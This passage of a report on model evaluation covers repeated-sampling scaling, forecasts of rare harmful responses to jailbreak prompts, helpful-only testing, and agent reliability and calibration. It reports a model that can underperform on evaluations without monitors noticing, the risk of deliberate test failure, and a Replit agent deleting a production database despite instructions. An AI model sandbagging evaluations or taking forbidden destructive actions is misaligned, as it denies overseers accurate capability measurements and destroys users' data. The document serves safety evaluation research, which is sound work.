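where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that depend on the model and the benchmark. A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench results has $b \approx 0.21$ and predicts that the model would solve about 70% of the problems within 2,500 attempts.

The curve did not always fit well. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's results on formal proofs clearly departed from it. The method also needs some successes to start from, and the small Pythia models solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts per problem.

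The slow growth is surprising, because repeated attempts at a single problem pay off much faster. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row but only a 0.004% chance of failing 1,000 times. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference by the mix of problems in a benchmark. As the easier problems reach certainty, the remaining failures come from harder and harder ones. They prove that if the density of problems with success rate $p$ behaves like $C\,p^{\,b-1}$ near zero, then for large $k$

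$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, a fixed number for any given $b$. Under mild conditions the reverse also holds, so a benchmark can follow this curve only if it has the right supply of very hard problems. The theory also explains an exception. Attempts to get harmful answers from Llama 3 8B succeeded faster than the curve allows, because every prompt in the test worked within the available number of attempts and there were no very hard cases left.

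Schaeffer and colleagues use this result to forecast pass@k. They estimate each problem's single-attempt success rate, fit a smooth distribution to those rates, and calculate pass@k from the distribution. A problem with no successes in 100 samples could have a success rate of one in 200 or one in a million, so they use only the number of such problems and infer the spread of rates below one in 100 from the fitted distribution. On artificial data with a known answer, the error in $b$ was about a tenth of the error from fitting a curve directly to pass@k. Equivalently, the method needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation for the same accuracy.

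Forecasts of dangerous capabilities are least reliable for tasks whose success rates are too low for the samples to measure. A task that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts and one that it can never solve will usually both show no successes in 100 samples. The tuned model in the earlier ten-problem example never solves four of its problems, but a smooth distribution fitted to its results would predict that its chance of solving them keeps rising slowly with more attempts. Tuning also pushes success rates toward 0 and 1, so a forecast made for one version of a model may be wrong for another.

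Evaluators can reduce this uncertainty by making more attempts where successes are rare. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) combines a fitted distribution of success rates with a sampling plan that gives harder problems a larger share of the attempts. AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps sampling where uncertainty is high and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough. Stopping because an estimate is stable would be risky for a hazardous task, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time can fail many times in a row, and the estimate would stay at zero throughout.

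### The most effective of 100,000 prompts

Users also vary their prompts, and a few prompts may work far better than the rest. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, to predict how effective the best prompt in a large set will be.

They begin by measuring the probability $p$ that each prompt in a small set produces the harmful behavior. This can be far below 1% and still measurable, since a developer can read the probability of a particular response directly from the model. They convert each $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and take the ten highest. Among extreme scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above $\psi$ should fall in a straight line as $\psi$ increases. Extending the line gives $Q(n)$, the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds:

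$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-c},$$

with positive constants $C$ and $c$ that come from the line.

Suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in $10^6$ attempts and the best of 1,000 works once in $10^4$. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula predicts that it will fall by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The best of 10,000 prompts would then work about once in 460 attempts, and the best of 100,000 about once in 60.

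Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using several Claude models from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which assumed that all the scores followed a bell curve, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error in a safety test, and the simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

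In most of these tests, the team forecast the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute but misses responses that give the same information in different words. In a smaller test, they sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in 75% of cases the forecasts were right about whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

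The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. But a determined user studies the model's replies and improves the next prompt, so the real risk could grow faster than forecast. The forecasts also covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the team tested, while popular models receive billions.

Jones and colleagues also calculate the chance of at least one harmful response when every prompt gets a single attempt:

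$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of working, trying each one once gives a 63% chance of at least one success. Testing only the worst prompt would therefore miss some of the risk.

### Which version of the model to test

The released version of a model may refuse a hazardous task that it could do. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, Astra scored 63% on 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical side of biological work, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score was 90%. These figures correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 mistakes. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its own scores, which would give 86% here. Both adjustments put Astra above the baseline.

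These corrections rely on guesses about what the model would have answered. Developers can find out by testing a "helpful-only" version, which they train to be useful but not to refuse. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports that the finished model refused to run online influence campaigns, so its score did not show whether it could. The helpful-only version attempted the tasks but performed well below the level needed to run a campaign by itself. OpenAI ran both versions of Astra on three tests that involve predicting laboratory measurements. The helpful-only version did slightly better on two and slightly worse on the third, and neither version reached OpenAI's threshold for concern on any of them.

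Even a helpful-only version may have lost some of the base model's rarer solutions if it went through the same reinforcement learning as the released model. On mathematics problems answered in a single reply, base models often overtake tuned ones after tens or hundreds of attempts. If the same happens on a hazardous task, testing any tuned version could understate what someone with the weights and a reliable way to check answers could achieve. Tuning also makes the released model's results more consistent, so a few attempts may give a precise estimate of its typical performance but not of what that person could achieve.

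Agent training tends to have the opposite effect, and trained models usually outperformed base models on multi-turn tasks no matter how many attempts each model got. A base model would be a poor choice for testing whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack, since it may not use its tools correctly. Evaluators should therefore use the best trained agent for long tasks and add the base model for short tasks with checkable answers. No published comparison seems to show how often the base model would outperform the trained one on hazardous tasks.

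The right version to test also depends on who has access to what. Customers of a commercial service get the released model behind its safeguards, but anyone who steals the weights or downloads them from an open release can change the model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which documents a Swiss family of open models, describes testing both release candidates and copies with their refusals removed whenever a test assumes a malicious user. Anthropic released one model in two forms, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners, so the risk from each depends on a different group of people. OpenAI's highest cyber scores for Astra come from tests without its production safeguards, so they are a better measure of the underlying model than of the product customers use.

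OpenAI also uses repeated attempts to test how well Astra resists harmful requests, again without the production safeguards. In one test, an automated attacker makes $n$ attempts to get unsafe help over several turns, and Astra passes only if every attempt fails. This is pass^k, with each safe response counting as a success. A model that resists 99% of independent attacks has a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row.

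### Fine-tuning as a test

Evaluators can also train a model further to bring out an ability. This is one form of elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that includes fine-tuning, better prompts, extra tools and teams of agents, and that ties the amount of effort to the resources of the relevant attackers. The review scores the policy 75% on this point and recommends more detail, such as how much computing power the developer would use for fine-tuning.

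A small amount of training can reveal abilities that prompting misses. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments, a brief round of training restored most of a model's ability to take a viewpoint that it no longer took when told to. But training can also create an ability, as it did when Sun and colleagues' model learned to solve puzzles it previously had practically no chance of solving. If an evaluator's training created a hazardous ability in this way, the result would show what a well-equipped attacker could build from the weights but greatly overstate what a customer could get by asking.

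Jones and colleagues point out that a search for bad behavior can also err in both directions. It may find behavior too rare to occur in practice or, if conducted in the wrong place, miss behavior that will occur. They suggest weighing forecasts against fine-tuning, since the two methods rest on different assumptions.

### When failure is reassuring

Current evaluations usually make between four and ten attempts per task. OpenAI allows up to four on SRE-Bench, and METR bases its time horizons on six. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (2026), AISI gave GPT-5.5 ten attempts to attack a simulated company network, and it succeeded twice. Two successes show that the model can do it, though its true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. If all ten attempts had failed, the true rate could still have been as high as 26%.

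The choice of measure can also change how large an advance appears. Irregular gave Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, ten long cyber challenges. The models look fairly similar when counted by challenges solved at least once, with nine for Astra and six for Sol, but Astra's average success rate was 59%, more than double Sol's 27%. The number of challenges solved matters more for judging whether an attack is possible at all, and the average success rate matters more for judging how easy it has become.

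OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, fine-tuning or longer attempts could reveal more capability. AISI now tests models at several token limits and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point beyond which more computation no longer helps a model solve harder tasks. It also expects to need forecasts from smaller runs. More tokens may not always help, and AISI notes that METR found less benefit from very high limits on some software tasks.

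How much a series of failures shows depends on the quality of the attempts as well as their number. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares how likely a test method is to produce a success from a model that has the ability with how likely it is to appear to produce one from a model that lacks it. The paper stresses that if the two probabilities are equal, the result is no evidence. This could happen if a lenient judge accepted wrong answers.

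Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the test never produces a false success. If the testing method would bring out the ability, when present, in 2% of attempts, 20 failures lower that probability only to 40%. If the method would bring it out in 30% of attempts, the same 20 failures lower the probability to less than 0.1%. Improving a weak method can therefore be more useful than making hundreds of extra attempts with it.

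To measure how strong a method is, the evaluator needs a positive control, a reference model known to have the ability. If the method rarely succeeds with that model, its failures with a new model are only weak evidence that the new model lacks the ability. The control can still mislead if the new model behaves differently when it detects a test. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on evaluations, Astra could do so without the company's monitors noticing. The calculations above all assume that failures happen by chance. If a model were failing deliberately, even 2,900 failures would not establish an upper limit on its ability.

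## What the trade means for reliability in use

An attacker may need only one success in hundreds of attempts, but a company that lets a model issue refunds needs nearly every attempt to succeed. The average score for a single attempt doesn't show whether a model can do that. Suppose two agents each have a pass@1 of 80% on a company's tasks. One has an 80% chance of completing any given task, while the other always completes the same four-fifths of the tasks and always fails the rest.

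| | 80% on every task | Always or never |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds (pass@1) | 80% | 80% |
| All eight attempts succeed (pass^8) | 17% | 80% |
| At least three of five attempts succeed | 94% | 80% |
| One of up to three attempts passes a verifier | 99% | 80% |

The agent that either always or never succeeds at a given task is much more reliable, and a single trial of each task shows how every later attempt will go. The company can therefore give its staff the fifth of tasks that the agent fails. With the other agent, nobody can tell in advance which customer will get the wrong refund, but a second attempt fixes most of the errors that someone notices.

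On tasks with a single reply, tuning often pushes success rates toward 0 or 1, which moves a model toward the right-hand column. This makes its failures easier to predict but retries less useful.

### Equal averages, unequal reliability

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, their customer-service test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists two successors to τ-bench, τ²-Bench Telecom and τ³-Banking, as legacy evaluations. *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version, reports that τ-bench still contains some unsolvable tasks after several revisions. These tasks lower pass^k no matter how reliable the agent is.

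*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same design. Its 507 tasks cover retail, hotel bookings, car insurance and two internal support desks. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, looks up records and changes them. A program checks the final state of the databases, so an attempt fails if the agent updates the wrong record or makes an extra change. Each model attempted every task 20 times.

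| Model | Pass@1 | Pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, have almost the same pass@1, but Astra's pass^20 is more than two and a half times as high. The published standard errors, which reflect how much success rates vary between tasks, suggest that this is because Astra is close to the always-or-never agent. They imply that two attempts by Astra at the same task agree on success or failure about 93% of the time, compared with 74% for Kimi.

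*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, contains a similar result. On one kind of task, Astra's pass^3 equaled its pass@3, so it solved each task either on all three attempts or on none.

An average can also hide large differences between kinds of work. In Li and colleagues' test, the older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of attempts at retail tasks and 8% at insurance tasks.

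### Two years of agent reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define reliability more broadly, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous. They divide it into four dimensions with twelve metrics:

- **Consistency** is whether an agent gets the same results, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
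- **Robustness** is whether it still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- **Predictability** is whether its confidence indicates when it will fail.
- **Safety** is how often it breaks important rules, and how much harm results.

If $p$ is an agent's success rate on a task, its outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

$$(2p-1)^2.$$

This score is 1 for a task the agent always or never completes and 0 for one it completes half the time. In the opening example, the agent with an 80% chance of completing each task scores 0.36, and the agent that either always or never completes a given task scores 1.

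The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 26 τ-bench airline tasks with no known errors and 165 GAIA tasks, which involve browsing the web and working with files. Over that period, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, although accuracy rose substantially. Most models handled tool failures well but were more sensitive to reworded instructions. Across runs, they tended to take the same kinds of action in a different order.

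The weak trend in consistency may come partly from how consistency is measured. When a model's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, and a model that fails every task every time gets a perfect score. The metric may also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues attribute that result to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

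The team also set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, so agents in ordinary use, with a higher temperature, may be less consistent than they were in these tests.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Even the best models are not fully reliable on simple questions that need a single reply, which offer fewer opportunities to go wrong than agent tasks do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that most people can answer, such as one asking how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The strictest score, family pass^4, requires a model to answer every variant correctly across repeated attempts.

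The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged only 86% on family pass^4, which requires four correct attempts at each of four variants of a question. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, the score would be only 61%. The much higher score of 86% suggests that mistakes cluster on particular questions. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

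These scores probably understate reliability on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues built the variants only from initial questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries.

All these tests compare finished products that differ in size, pretraining data and much else, so they don't isolate the effect of tuning. Li and colleagues, however, tested two already tuned models before and after further training with GRPO on tasks like those in their benchmark. Pass@1 rose from 51.7% to 60.8% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 5.7% to 13.3% for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The standard errors imply that two attempts by the larger model at the same task agreed about 73% of the time before this training and 80% afterward. For the smaller model, agreement fell from about 93% to 89%, because it no longer failed nearly every time. Each result comes from a single training run,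 but the larger model's result fits the other evidence that reinforcement learning can make agents both better and more consistent.

### When attempts agree on a mistake

When there is no verifier, people often use agreement between answers as a check. A system can ask the model twice and send the question to a person if the answers differ. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on every question and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. Two attempts agree 68% of the time, and 94% of the answers they agree on are right. If a model is instead always right on 80% of questions and always gives the same wrong answer on each of the rest, its two answers always agree and only 80% are right, so the check catches none of its errors.

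Majority voting helps little for the same reason. Karouzos and colleagues found that voting over 16 answers raised the final Olmo 3 Think model's accuracy on school mathematics by only 0.4 points.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked five base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and their tuned versions 22,267 trivia and general-knowledge questions. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%. The base models each gave between 38 and 104 confident wrong answers, while the tuned models each gave between 560 and 2,061.

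The tuned models also gave more answers that were both confident and right, so the raw counts of confident wrong answers exaggerate the problem. But only 74–89% of the tuned models' confident answers were right, compared with 96–97% for the base models. In a separate comparison, three pairs of base and tuned models received identical plain prompts. The tuned models still gave 4 to 14 times as many confident wrong answers, so the chat format can't explain the whole increase.

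The team took the questions that tuned models had confidently answered wrong and sampled ten more answers to each. Of these new answers, 68% repeated the same false answer. That is to be expected, because the team had selected answers to which the models gave a high probability. A better test is whether disagreement between samples can separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer shows more disagreement than a randomly chosen right one. It was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned ones, where guessing at random would score 0.50.

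### Many copies, one mistake

The same problem affects organizations that run many copies of a model. Suppose 1,000 offices use one model for the same task. If each copy has an independent 80% chance of success, about 200 will fail, nearly always between 160 and 240. With an always-or-never model, either all 1,000 succeed or all 1,000 fail, so a backup copy of the same model wouldn't help. The average number of failures over many tasks is the same, but an organization can absorb 200 scattered errors more easily than 1,000 simultaneous ones.

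A model from another developer may sometimes help. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026) compares five models with built-in web search on 423 difficult questions. All five failed 244 of them, and another 49 were each solved by exactly one model. Some questions may be too hard for any current model, so the shared failures don't prove that the models work the same way. The 49 questions show that switching models can sometimes recover an answer, but the user still has to recognize which model is right.

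### Confidence after tuning

A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Confidence can mean the probability the model gives to its answer, the agreement among its samples, or a number it writes when someone asks how sure it is. Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting answers into $M$ groups by confidence and calculating the expected calibration error,

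$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\big|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero.

In a well-known early example, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that tuning made the model's calibration worse. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the tuned model's matched it less well. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites the report among several studies with the same finding.

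Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can also make a model overconfident. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on AIME 2024 in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. Its accuracy improved, but its average confidence rose from 0.88 to above 0.98, and the calibration error from overconfidence grew from 0.31 to 0.36. Training with a reward of 0 or 1 doesn't favor expressing doubt, because a wrong answer scores the same whether it is hesitant or confident.

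Results from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) seem to point the other way, but the improvement they show in calibration came from higher accuracy. Training OLMo-2-7B-Instruct with RLVR on questions that combine several facts raised its accuracy from 16.4% to 61.7% and lowered its calibration error from 0.79 to 0.38. A model that is always certain has a calibration error equal to the share of its answers that are wrong, which was also 0.38 after training. The trained model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before, with an AUROC of 0.51.

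The same paper describes RLCR, a method that adds a Brier-score penalty for inaccurate confidence, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. With the penalty, calibration error fell to 0.09 and accuracy was almost unchanged at 61.3%.

Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy on competition mathematics, where RLCR scored 4.3 points below their own method. Their method has the model write its confidence after its solution and trains the two parts with separate rewards. The target for the confidence combines the result of the individual attempt with the share of the group's attempts that succeeded. The method lowered Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched GRPO's accuracy. So a model can apparently learn to reason better without becoming overconfident.

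Evidence of this kind is weaker for preference tuning. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that SFT kept Qwen3-4B well calibrated, while DPO and reinforcement learning on the same data made its calibration worse. However, for two of the datasets, the rejected response in every DPO pair was an empty string, which is very different from ordinary preference data.

Rabanser and colleagues tested finished products and found that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Developers may now be training for it directly. But the models' ability to tell their successes from their failures improved on τ-bench and not on GAIA. A model can be well calibrated without that ability. For example, an agent that always solves 80% of tasks and never solves the rest would be perfectly calibrated if it claimed 80% confidence on every task, but its confidence couldn't be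 used to predict which tasks it would fail.

### Choosing a model for a particular use

An inconsistent model can be very useful with a good verifier. Qwen3.8-27B completed 52% of Li and colleagues' tasks on one attempt and 89% within 20. A company could get much of that improvement if it had a program to check each result and could undo each failed attempt before the next. That company should compare models by pass@k at the number of attempts it can run. The agent's own report is a poor substitute for a verifier, because many failed attempts in the test ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records.

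A large gap between a model's success rate with one attempt and with many can also be a reason to train it further on the task. However, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, neither predicts nor limits what such training will achieve.

If the company has no verifier, pass^k on its own tasks is a better guide. The company should test the agent several times on each kind of task, with the turn limit it will use in practice, since an agent that relies on correcting its mistakes does worse when it has few turns. It can then have people do the tasks that the model often fails.

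Rewording a question may reveal errors that repeating it would miss. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that when the typical model failed a question, it answered at least one rewording correctly 64% of the time. The model also failed at least one rewording of 18% of the questions it had answered correctly. A system that flagged every question where the wording changed the answer would catch nearly two-thirds of the errors but flag at least a fifth of all questions.

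When an action is irreversible, a second attempt can't repair the first. Rabanser and colleagues mention that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. An agent that makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of making at least one within 1,000 actions. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower than that, a tester would need about 3,000 actions in a row without a serious mistake. Five or twenty attempts at each of a few hundred harmless tasks can't show this, especially if the attempts at each task tend to have the same outcome. Even an agent with a high pass^k therefore needs human approval, spending limits and backups.

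In creative work, a person usually looks at several suggestions and picks one, so a bad suggestion does little harm and a repetitive model is less useful. For such work, Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving out their measure of whether an agent takes the same steps each time. They also note that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone.

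Someone choosing a career may benefit from different suggestions each time, but someone asking how two medicines interact needs the same correct answer every time. If a tuned model gives that person a wrong answer, asking it again may only make them more confident in the mistake, so checking an independent source is safer.
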